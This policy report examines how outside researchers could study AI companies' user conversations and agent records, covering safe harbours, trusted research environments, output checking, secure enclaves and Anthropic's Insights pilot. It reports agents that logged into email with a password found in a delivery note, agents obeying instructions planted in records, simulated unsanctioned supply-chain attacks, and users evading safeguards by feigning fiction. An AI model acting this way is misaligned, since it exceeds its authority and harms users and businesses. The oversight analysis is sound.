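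The strongest objection to giving the custodian a copy of millions of private conversations is that thieves would have a second target. The custodian could avoid this by leaving the conversations on the company's computers and controlling who may use them there. But it would then depend on the company's engineers, as Social Science One depended on Facebook's, so it would need a legal right to inspect how they select the records.

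The custodian would also need money that companies can't withdraw after an unwelcome study. A levy based on each company's number of users, set several years in advance, would work better than voluntary donations. Even a well-funded custodian might refuse too many requests for fear of a leak, so it should have deadlines for its decisions, and a separate panel should hear researchers' appeals.

### Safe harbours

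Researchers who test a chatbot through an ordinary account don't need a committee's approval, but they may break the company's terms of service. A researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a research account, or explain each suspension and offer an appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, but Stanford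 HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection.

The EU code, published that July, goes further than most companies had gone. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, promise not to retaliate against external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service or misuse personal data, and must follow a disclosure policy that normally delays publication by no more than 30 business days. Because the promise is written for evaluators, it may not protect a student who finds a flaw through a personal account.

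A safe harbour would have covered the scripted crisis tests by Nepal and colleagues, and might encourage other researchers to try riskier tests. But it doesn't give researchers any data from the company, so it can't replace access for any of the three requests.

### Dividing up the decision

| Arrangement | Who selects researchers | Who pays | Who can refuse | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
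| 2020 election studies | Meta chose two leaders, who chose the rest | Meta, except for the academics' own pay | Meta, before the project began | Nobody |
| Social Science One | Academics and peer reviewers | Foundations | Facebook, in effect, by not delivering data | Nobody |
| DSA Article 40, non-public data | The regulator | Researchers' funders; the company pays for mediation | The regulator | Courts; companies can also seek mediation |
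| AI Act inspection | The Commission | The Commission pays its experts | The company, at the risk of a fine | EU courts |
| EU code of practice | The company | The company provides free access | The company, under published criteria | Nobody, though the AI Office can check compliance |
| Independent custodian (proposed) | The custodian | Companies, through a levy | The custodian | A separate panel, then courts |
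| Safe harbour | Researchers choose themselves | Researchers | The company, by suspending an account | The company, if it offers appeals |

For request A, it would probably be best if a regulator or custodian chose the researchers and the company had a short period to object on the DSA's two grounds. The same body could appoint the members of a company's access committee, which would be quicker than setting up a new institution. For request B, the Commission's inspectors could secure the evidence and then, if the law allowed, share it with outside investigators to study.

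Someone also has to check the data. Giglietto caught Facebook's error only because the company had published other figures to compare with the dataset. An AI company could make such checks routine by publishing monthly counts of conversations by country and product, along with the date of every change to its safeguards. Researchers could then compare their sample with the counts and see whether the company had changed its crisis responses during the month they studied.

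## Analysing individual records in a trusted research environment

In British health research, teams approved to use record-level data usually analyse it in a trusted research environment. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, count about 100 of these environments. Researchers work on the data there instead of receiving copies, so the custodian doesn't have to trust hundreds of institutions to keep it safe. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) reports that the government now expects major holders of human genomic data to work this way.

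### From raw records to released results

Designs vary, but a typical project goes through these steps:

1. Staff prepare an extract with only the records and fields that the project needs.
2. One team keeps the names and addresses, and another keeps everything else. A code links the two. It differs for each project, so two research teams can't use it to combine their files.
3. The researcher logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and sees a desktop that runs on the custodian's computers.
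4. That desktop has no internet connection and blocks copying to the researcher's own machine.
5. The researcher uses software that staff have installed, and asks them to bring in anything else.
6. The system logs what each person opens and runs.
7. To take out a result, the researcher submits the file with an explanation of what it contains.
8. Checkers at the airlock release the file, return it for changes or refuse it.

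No software can stop a researcher from photographing the screen, so these environments still depend on vetting and contracts.

Genomics England, which holds genomes from patients with cancer and rare conditions, passes both imports and exports through its airlock. *Airlock*, by Sato and O'Donovan, explains that staff check that an export fits the scope of a project registered at least a month earlier. They sort data into five risk tiers. Participant IDs and raw sequences are in the top tier and hardly ever leave, while scripts and methods notes are in the bottom one. A committee decides difficult cases, and staff treat its past decisions as precedents.

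### Running code on records nobody browses

Many environments let researchers look through the records on the remote desktop. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying family doctors' patient records in England, does not. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind it, doesn't think replacing names with codes is secure enough, because the rest of a record often identifies the patient.

An OpenSAFELY researcher writes code to select patients and variables, then tests it on randomly generated dummy data on their own computer. The researcher submits the code through GitHub, a code-sharing site, and must make it public once any results are shared. OpenSAFELY runs the code in the data centres where the records are already held, and the researcher sees only tables, graphs and log files. A public web page lists every job, who requested it and when. An AI company could easily publish a similar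 page, which would let users see what outsiders had asked about their conversations.

This design suits request A, to measure how often users in crisis get harmful replies, because the researchers know what they want to count. It is worse for exploration, since random data don't contain the unexpected patterns in the real records. The Bennett Institute sees this limitation as partly a benefit because it discourages researchers from adjusting an analysis midway in ways that could bias the findings.

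Useful dummy data would also be harder to make for chat logs. Random blood pressures are good enough for testing code, but researchers can't use random words to test whether software recognises a user in crisis. They would need invented conversations or published ones, such as those in WildChat. For Request B, to find out why agents acted outside their instructions, the investigators need the remote desktop because they have to read the records.

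### What checkers look for

A table can expose someone without naming them if a number in it describes very few people. Genomics England tells researchers to mask counts below 5 for patients' traits. OpenSAFELY removes counts of 7 or fewer and rounds the rest. The *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rules of UK LLC, a service that links data from long-running British population studies, set the minimum at 10 and also ban zeros. A zero can reveal something about a whole group. If a table shows that no villagers in their forties tested negative for a disease, their neighbours know that everyone tested in that group had it.

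Minimum counts don't protect a contributor that is much larger than the others. Suppose 12 businesses' AI agents made 10,000 payments last month, and one business's agents made 9,300 of them. The count of 12 is high enough to pass, but the total nearly gives away the largest business's figure. Dominance rules catch totals like this. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes ACRO, a free tool that by default flags a total if the two largest contributors account for 90% or more of it.

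Checkers also look for hidden data. Northern Ireland's health data service, the Honest Broker Service, treats hidden spreadsheet tabs and text coloured to match its background as possible breaches. Under its *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), anyone who deliberately tries to hide data faces sanctions, and their institution may too.

### How long checking takes and what it costs

At OpenSAFELY, two trained people check every file independently. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, 91% of which got an answer within seven days. Staff timed 75 reviews, and about 95% took less than half an hour. Even if each checker had spent half an hour on every request, the total would have been 447 hours, about a fifth of one full-time job over those 16 months. The Honest Broker Service allows up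 to 20 working days for final results.

OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 25% of file rejections to researchers not giving enough context, and about 20% to small counts that they had failed to remove properly.

Checking by hand gets expensive at a larger scale. Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 each, they would cost £4 million a year. UK Biobank has instead advertised a contract worth about £2 million for software that rates each file red, amber or green, and intends to have it in place around the end of 2026. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026) also calls for a confidence score for each researcher, which will determine how staff review amber files. A good record is weak evidence that a researcher can be trusted, because,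 as Jefferson and Smith point out, the UK Biobank data that appeared for sale had come from accredited institutions with legitimate access.

Software can't yet replace the checkers, because the same number may be harmless in one table and revealing in another. ACRO marks each result as a pass, a fail or a case for review, and a person decides. It doesn't compare a new table with earlier ones, so it can't catch someone who subtracts one table from another. Researchers can request an exception to a rule if they give a reason. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, says that all the major secure environments in British social science and public health allow exceptions, except in Northern Ireland.

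### Models and code that carry data out

A model trained inside a trusted research environment may memorise some of the records, and a checker can't see them by opening the model file. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites a British study that found that these environments were short of the knowledge and tools to check trained models. UK LLC doesn't allow any AI model to leave its environment. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing some exports after simulated attacks on the model, with stricter treatment where an attack is more likely or a leak would do more harm. It also suggests leaving a model in a secure system that outsiders can query.

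medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model inside the environment and take out only what they learned from it. The usual objection is that other scientists can't reproduce a result without the model. They could, however, apply to test it in the same environment. For most AI safety questions the finding is an error rate or an explanation anyway, so a ban on exporting models trained on users' conversations would cost little.

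Code also needs checking. Many data scientists write it in notebooks, which can store the output of each command next to the command. In 2025, some of UK Biobank's researchers accidentally published participants' data along with their code.

### Removing names from conversations

Software can reliably delete a column of names from a table, but it has to find each name in a conversation before deleting it. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) tested their tool Philter on clinical notes from a Californian hospital system, and it caught 99.46% of the identifying details. At that rate, a million conversations with two such details each would still contain about 10,800 of them after filtering. The rate would probably be lower for chat logs, because users misspell names, use nicknames and switch languages.

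Details other than names can also identify people. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical case descriptions. An AI company should therefore treat its users' conversations as identifiable even after cleaning them, and rely on the other controls.

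The most important control is to limit who reads individual records. Outside researchers should read only conversations from users who explicitly agreed to this, plus the records of a specific incident under investigation. The environment could show them one conversation at a time, in random order and without a search box, so that nobody can look up an acquaintance. A researcher who recognises someone should stop reading and report it. Incident investigators need to search, but only within the runs the committee approved.

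Some of this material is distressing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder from their work. Researchers on request A would spend days reading about suicide. Software should label conversations by subject beforehand, so that researchers can refuse a subject or read about it in short sessions, and the project budget should include counselling. Company staff must remove child sexual abuse material before researchers arrive, because researchers generally can't legally possess it.

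A reader may also find a user who seems to be in danger now. A code links the conversation to the account, so the reader can pass the code to the company's crisis team without learning who the user is.

The health rules for releasing results were written mainly for statistics, so an AI company would have to add some for text:

| What the researcher wants to take out | What the checkers should require |
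|---|---|
| Counts or rates | At least 10 users behind each number, however many conversations they had, and no dominant user or business |
| A user's words | A paraphrase, unless the user agreed to quotation |
| Steps from an agent's record | No passwords, names or customers' secrets |
| Code or notebooks | No stored output or pasted text |
| A model trained on users' conversations | It stays inside |

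The company shouldn't employ the output checkers, because checkers see every finding before publication and could call an embarrassing one a privacy risk. *Operations in Output checking*, which summarises good practice from a workshop of more than 15 organisations, tells checkers not to judge the quality of the research. Those who check AI safety research should follow the same rule and cite a specific reason for every refusal.

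### Containing AI coding agents

Researchers increasingly let AI agents write and run their code. An agent normally sends what it reads to its developer's servers, and trusted research environments exist to prevent such transfers. UK LLC avoids the problem by not letting anyone bring in a pre-trained model, although it expects to relax that policy.

The OpenSAFELY design is a better solution because the agent can work on dummy data outside the environment and never see a real record. The finished code then runs once inside. Staff should still review the code, because an agent could write a program that copies records into a log file.

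If Request B's investigators want an agent's help, the agent has to run instead on a model hosted inside the environment, with no internet connection and with access only to the approved runs. It shouldn't be able to submit files to the airlock. Letting an agent read other agents' records is particularly dangerous because the records may contain instructions, such as a malicious web page's command to forward all emails, and the agent might obey them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations. The environment's barriers therefore have to hold even if the agent tries to get around them. Investigators should also be free to choose another company's model, so that they don't depend on the company they are investigating.

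### Studying a model without holding it

Researchers already study the internals of some models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed at Northeastern University, runs large models with public weights on an American supercomputer. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes code specifying which of a model's internal values to read or change, and NDIF runs it on a model shared by many users and returns the results. NDIF's *The Fabric* advertises the service as free and open for use.

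NDIF shows that remote access is good enough for detailed interpretability work, but it doesn't have to protect any confidential information. Its software lets users read a model's parameters, which an AI company would have to block.

A secure enclave lets an evaluator test a company's model without being able to copy its weights, and it keeps the company from training its next model on the test questions. The enclave is a part of a computer chip that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both parties first check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program it is running. The company then puts in its model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

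OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tested AI models in secure enclaves at least twice. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with staff from Anthropic and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. They ran biology questions on an open-source model that stood in for Anthropic's own, so the pilot was a small test that put no valuable weights at risk. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 trial with Google, which tested a proprietary model on unpublished questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. This trial makes enclaves a realistic option for testing a closed model with secret questions, though analysing the model's activations on users' prompts would be a further step.

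Enclaves can also help prove which model an evaluator tested. The company publishes a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. The enclave calculates and signs the hash of the model it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the company hasn't substituted a better-behaved version. To show that customers get the same model, the servers that answer customers would also have to sign the hashes of the models they run.

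These signatures are only as reliable as the chips. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company has if it owns the servers, so an outside body should host the enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid trusting the chip, because they show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer and keep the model's weights secret. But they are slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which might be fast enough for spot checks but not for thousands of test questions.

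### Request B in the environment

In the example of the delivery firm, whose agents read a supplier's emails, the committee approved access to six runs. Company engineers copy the runs and the incident file into the environment and publish a hash of each file, so nobody can change the evidence later unnoticed. The three investigators log in to a remote desktop and read the runs step by step.

Suppose they notice that in four of the runs the agent found the email password in an old delivery note. To test whether this mattered, they rerun the exact model from that step, using a simulated email system so that it can't break into a real one. The agent logs in during 31 of the 50 reruns where the note contains the password, and in none of the 50 where the password has been removed. That is good evidence that the password made the break-in possible, but the investigators still have to explain why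 the agent treated the password as one it was allowed to use.

They then ask to take out a report with those figures and five quotations. The checkers grant an exception to the minimum of 10 for "four of the six runs", because runs aren't people and the number reveals nothing about anyone. They approve the four quotations of the agent's own steps and ask for a paraphrase of the fifth, which comes from an employee's email.

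### Request C in the environment

The researcher with the activation probe hardly needs to enter the environment. They build the probe on synthetic text and practise on an open model through NDIF. They then submit the probe as a plain list of numbers, because some common model file formats can contain a hidden program. The company's system runs the probe on 100,000 real prompts, calculating the activations as it goes and deleting them afterwards.

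Company staff label a random sample of the prompts, plus those that the probe flagged, without seeing the probe's scores. The researcher analyses the scores and labels inside the environment and asks to take out a table of error rates by language. The probe missed 14 dangerous prompts in Danish, and 11 of them came from one person. The checkers therefore have the researcher combine Danish with Swedish and Norwegian, even though 14 looks like enough to publish.

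If the probe does badly, the researcher may want to retrain it on real prompts. The retrained probe would then have to stay inside the environment, because its weights could reveal information from the conversations. The company could still use it, and the researcher could publish how much it had improved.

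## Using a model to summarise conversations that no researcher reads

In a secure environment, someone still has to read users' conversations. Alternatively, a model can read them, and researchers receive only totals and general descriptions. Anthropic built a tool for this called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, and in 2026 the company let three outside groups design studies using the tool. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

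### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original system, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how outsiders used it. A study goes through these steps:

1. The company draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the same set of questions about it. Some questions have fixed answers to choose from, and others ask for a sentence. Ordinary software answers simple ones, such as how many messages the user sent.
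3. Software counts the fixed answers. It turns each written answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
4. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short description, leaving out private details.
5. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before sharing it.

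Suppose a user asks Claude how to get a deposit back from a landlord in Leeds. Claude might record the task as "get advice on recovering a rental deposit", omitting Leeds. The researcher would see a group called something like "Resolve disputes with landlords", its size, and Claude's answers to the other questions about the conversations in that group. When Anthropic uses the tool for research, nobody at the company reads the conversations either.

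Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the system on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, it assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Most safety research depends on other kinds of question, such as how the model behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic warns that the 2024 paper didn't validate these, so nobody should cite its accuracy figures in support of answers to them.

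Insights is better at finding patterns nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's safety staff used it to discover a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace results back to accounts. Outside researchers get the version with those protections on, so they cannot see small groups.

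### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI took a more structured approach in *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, which it called the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use to date. Harvard economist David Deming worked on the study (Harvard Gazette, 2025). According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, OpenAI removed personal information from more than a million conversations, and models then sorted the messages into categories without anyone reading them. The researchers also used a data clean room, a secure system that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

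For work tasks, the categories came from an existing American list of occupational activities. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that a small model, GPT-5 mini, matched each conversation to the closest activity. A standard list makes it easy to compare ChatGPT use with employment statistics, but the model files any use that isn't on the list under something else. Insights can reveal such a use because Claude describes the task in its own words before the software groups anything.

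According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI also excluded under-18s, people who weren't logged in, deleted and banned accounts, and users who had opted out of training. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But a study of users in crisis that followed the same rules would miss every known minor, and a study of misuse would miss the accounts that OpenAI had banned for it.

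Other companies' published analyses also rely on software. Microsoft studied its workplace assistant in what *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) calls an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could read the raw data and the privacy team had to approve any totals before they left it. OpenAI went further in October 2026 and released data for others to analyse. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announces downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can combine these figures with other statistics, but they can't have ChatGPT conversations classified according to their own questions.

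### Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* described a pilot in which outside researchers could ask their own questions. The partners were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Anthropic chose them without an open call, because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew them and trusted them to put up with the problems of a pilot. That is sensible for a trial, but a fair access programme can't rely on a company inviting people it knows.

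Work began in February 2026. Anthropic gave each group a guide to the tool and signed an agreement limiting its right to review the research to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no other say over the content, and the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is a broad enough category that a company could misuse the right to review it. In this case, Anthropic reports that it asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described the tool.

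Each group proposed its research questions and the wording Claude would use. Anthropic's researchers helped with the wording, and the groups tested it on WildChat, a public collection of donated conversations. The groups could then revise their questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them. Anthropic ran the final versions on its own servers and paid for the runs. Each study used a separate sample from April and May 2026. For METR, Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare usage before and after the release.

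Staff then read every group description. Anthropic sent the researchers most of the descriptions of misuse, but withheld details of how users had got around its safeguards. It gave a short reason each time it altered or removed something.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people divide work with AI | How users feel and how Claude behaves | How much time coding agents save |
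| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Groups altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

In every study the affected groups were larger than average, so the percentage of groups affected understates how much data was involved. It is also slightly unclear which data Stanford did not receive. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most misuse and withheld only the methods. This discrepancy could matter a great deal in a study of harm, though it hardly affects a study of office work.

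The researchers had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a first write-up. After a privacy test by Imperial College London, Anthropic published the data that the groups had received, so others can now check the analysis. But Anthropic found the process slow and labour-intensive, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand it. For now, interested researchers can fill in a form.

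### What the three groups found

Stanford has published a full paper, for which Shao and colleagues used 17 questions and received 891 groups. They classified 56% of the tasks as consequential or high-stakes, meaning that mistakes would affect other people, be hard to undo or cause serious damage. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, and the researchers worried that human oversight might weaken where it matters most.

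About half the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. In 42% of these, the user's vague request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction.

Some of these percentages are easy to misread because they don't cover all conversations. The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, so consequential or high-stakes tasks appeared in about 37% of all conversations. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless put the figure at over half of Claude conversations. The paper's abstract reports that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this counts only the 175,000 in which the user was trying to learn. Claude taught the user something in 47% of all conversations.

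Oxford and METR were still completing their write-ups in August, so their findings are preliminary. Oxford found that when Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. This doesn't show which caused which, since a cheerful user may also bring out a warmer reply. METR found that newer models appeared to save users more time. To calculate the time saved, METR used Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. It checked Claude's estimates against known times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated.

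### How the summaries can mislead

Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even if the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. If researchers ask what the assistant did wrong, Claude will likewise report a fault in every conversation, including those where the assistant did nothing wrong.

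Group descriptions can exaggerate problems further. Claude writes them under instructions to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so that safety staff don't miss anything. It can describe legal help as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these groups to measure how common a harm is.

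The size of a group is also partly accidental. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. The software can split one topic into several groups because Claude phrased it differently, or merge unrelated topics that are too small to report separately. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

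Questions with fixed answers avoid the grouping problem, and Anthropic recommends them for measuring how common something is. But the results still depend on the wording. Shao and colleagues asked Claude to classify users' politeness, and it labelled 81.5% of conversations "blunt". The definition included "bare requests with no softening language", so someone who typed "translate this paragraph" could count as blunt. The definition of "neutral" also described users who left out words such as "please", so a small change to either definition might have moved a large share of users between the two categories.

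The finding that people lead the work in 72% of conversations may have the same weakness. Claude chose the answer "human leads, AI assists" for these conversations, but the definition of that answer was only that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That could describe a user who supplies one missing fact and leaves the rest to Claude.

Researchers would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations and labelling them by hand. The Stanford team could do this only on WildChat. For each question, they labelled ten conversations and compared their labels with a small Claude model's, which at first agreed 56% of the time. They then rewrote the questions until the model agreed on all ten. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they had adjusted the questions to fit those ten conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations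 would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 74%.

They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were well spread across the categories. This can reveal questions that are useless because nearly every conversation gets the same answer. It can't show that the answers are right, since a model choosing at random would also spread them evenly.

WildChat is also a poor stand-in for Claude's users. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat's first release as conversations with older ChatGPT models, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The dataset contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's researchers fix this by rewording their questions over several weeks.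 Outside groups couldn't do the same, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic can therefore ask better questions about its users than outside groups can, even when both use the same tool.

Anthropic dropped one set of Oxford's results for this reason. It strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions, so it removed all the answers to that question, and the 3.33% in the table excludes them. Anthropic disclosed the removal, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. But outsiders couldn't test its suspicion, and a less honest company could give the same explanation for removing an embarrassing result. A better rule would be to give the researchers the doubtful results with a warning, then have someone independent check the question against conversations whose users had agreed to let researchers read them.

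In an earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used its own staff's Claude Code records, which it could read. It checked 100 randomly chosen messages that the software had classified as typed by a person, and found no obvious mistakes. Researchers who plan to use Insights could first run a small study like this on records they are allowed to read.

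### The AI Observatory's criticism

Researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions set up the AI Observatory because they didn't think companies' reports were enough. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, one of the Observatory's leaders, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" those reports. The Observatory complains that companies filter out much of what people do with AI before publishing an analysis, and it puts the missing share at 48%.

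Its own sample has 24,521 conversations from between 2023 and 2025, taken from seven existing datasets. They involve about 5,000 users and 52 models from several companies. Covering several companies is useful because a single company's report can't show how use differs between them. But all the users had agreed to share their conversations, and the sample is a tenth the size of each sample in Anthropic's pilot. The 48% is therefore better evidence that filtering matters than it is of how much any particular company leaves out today.

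A larger independent source, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, has since appeared. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of Americans. About one in ten was mainly about health. Researchers can compare these findings with OpenAI's figures, although the panel has the usual bias of donated data.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have answered the Observatory directly. The pilot let outsiders choose the questions, but it doesn't settle the argument over filtering, because Anthropic still drew the samples and decided what to remove. Companies could answer the criticism by publishing how many conversations they exclude at each stage and why. Outsiders could then see whether a filter had removed 1% of conversations or half of them, without seeing anything private.

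### Request A through Insights

Insights suits request A, the study of how often users in crisis get harmful replies, because it can cover a random sample. The researchers would need a few narrow questions with fixed answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user say that they are thinking about suicide or self-harm now? | Yes; no; can't tell |
| If yes, what was the most serious problem in the assistant's replies? | Gave information that could help the user hurt themselves; encouraged the user; ignored what the user had said; **nothing notable**; can't tell |
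| Which version of the model replied, and how many messages were there? | Filled in by software |

The "nothing notable" answer is essential because without it, Claude would have to find a problem in every crisis conversation it could assess, including those where the assistant did everything right. In its questions about friction, Stanford similarly told Claude to answer "No friction detected" if there was none. The researchers could add an open question about what happened, but only to understand the cases they had counted.

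Sample size is the next problem. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and 4% of those users get a harmful reply, a sample of 250,000, as in the pilot, would contain 250 crisis conversations and ten harmful replies. Ten may fall below the minimum group size the system will report. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a privacy study of the original Clio design, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, and Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially. To find 50 harmful replies, the researchers would need about 1.25 million conversations. Analysing that many would cost around $610 at the 2024 price, so cost doesn't justify using a small sample.

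Even a large sample of conversations may contain very few examples of a rare event. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and reported that requests breaking Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that figure came from the sample alone, it represents at most five conversations. Searching for the relevant conversations first would help. In a study of personal advice, Anthropic started with a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those where someone wanted advice. A team working on request A could similarly run a crisis classifier first, then ask its detailed questions only about the conversations the classifier found.

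Claude's false alarms would still inflate the result, as they do when software searches for crisis conversations. Suppose 4% of crisis conversations contain a harmful reply, and Claude detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The researchers would see a rate of 8.4% instead of 4%.

They can correct this if they know how often Claude is wrong. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

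(8.4% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 4%

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the false-alarm rate on these conversations was actually 7%, the same 8.4% would mean a true rate of about 1.7%. Establishing the error rates would require people to read some of the conversations, which nobody did in the pilot. That would break the principle that no person reads any conversation, but without it the study could be wrong by a factor of two without anyone knowing.

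The researchers should also find out what the company's review has removed. Anthropic withheld groups of conversations that described ways around its safeguards, and some users in crisis may get dangerous information that way, for example by pretending to write a novel. Anthropic could keep the method secret but still count those conversations in the total.

### Why requests B and C need another route

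Insights can't answer request B. In the example of the delivery firm, investigators want to know why agents read a supplier's emails in six runs. All six come from one customer, so the system would drop them for having too few accounts. The pilot also excluded business customers. Even if the system kept the runs, a description such as "agents used credentials found in documents" wouldn't show which step led to the login. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't pick out a single example of extreme misuse or prove that something didn't happen. Insights might help investigators find out whether many other customers' agents had done the same thing, but only after they had understood the original incident by reading its records.

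Request C, to test an activation probe on real prompts, fails for a different reason. Insights works on the text of conversations, while the probe needs the model's activations. Anthropic could perhaps have software record the probe's score as one more answer about each conversation. The researcher would learn, say, that the probe gave high scores to 80% of the conversations that Claude labelled dangerous. But if the probe's score conflicted with Claude's label, the researcher couldn't read the prompt to check which was right. Testing the probe properly requires a score and a reliable label for each prompt, and Insights never releases results for individual prompts.

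## Testing whether released results can identify someone

A research programme can keep every conversation inside a secure system and still expose someone through the results it publishes. Anyone can now download the group descriptions from Anthropic's pilot and compare them with other information they have. Before a release like this, the company has to test whether someone could trace any of the results to a person.

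### What counts as anonymous

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) set three tests. The law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises each one in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

| Test | Data pass if | How data from a chatbot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details belongs to only one person | Only one user in the file writes in Welsh about beekeeping |
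| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to other data about the same person | A scientist describes an experiment that they have also published |
| No inference | The data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about one person | Every user at a small firm has asked about redundancy, so each named employee has too |

Data that pass all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, because a failure doesn't always let anyone identify a person.

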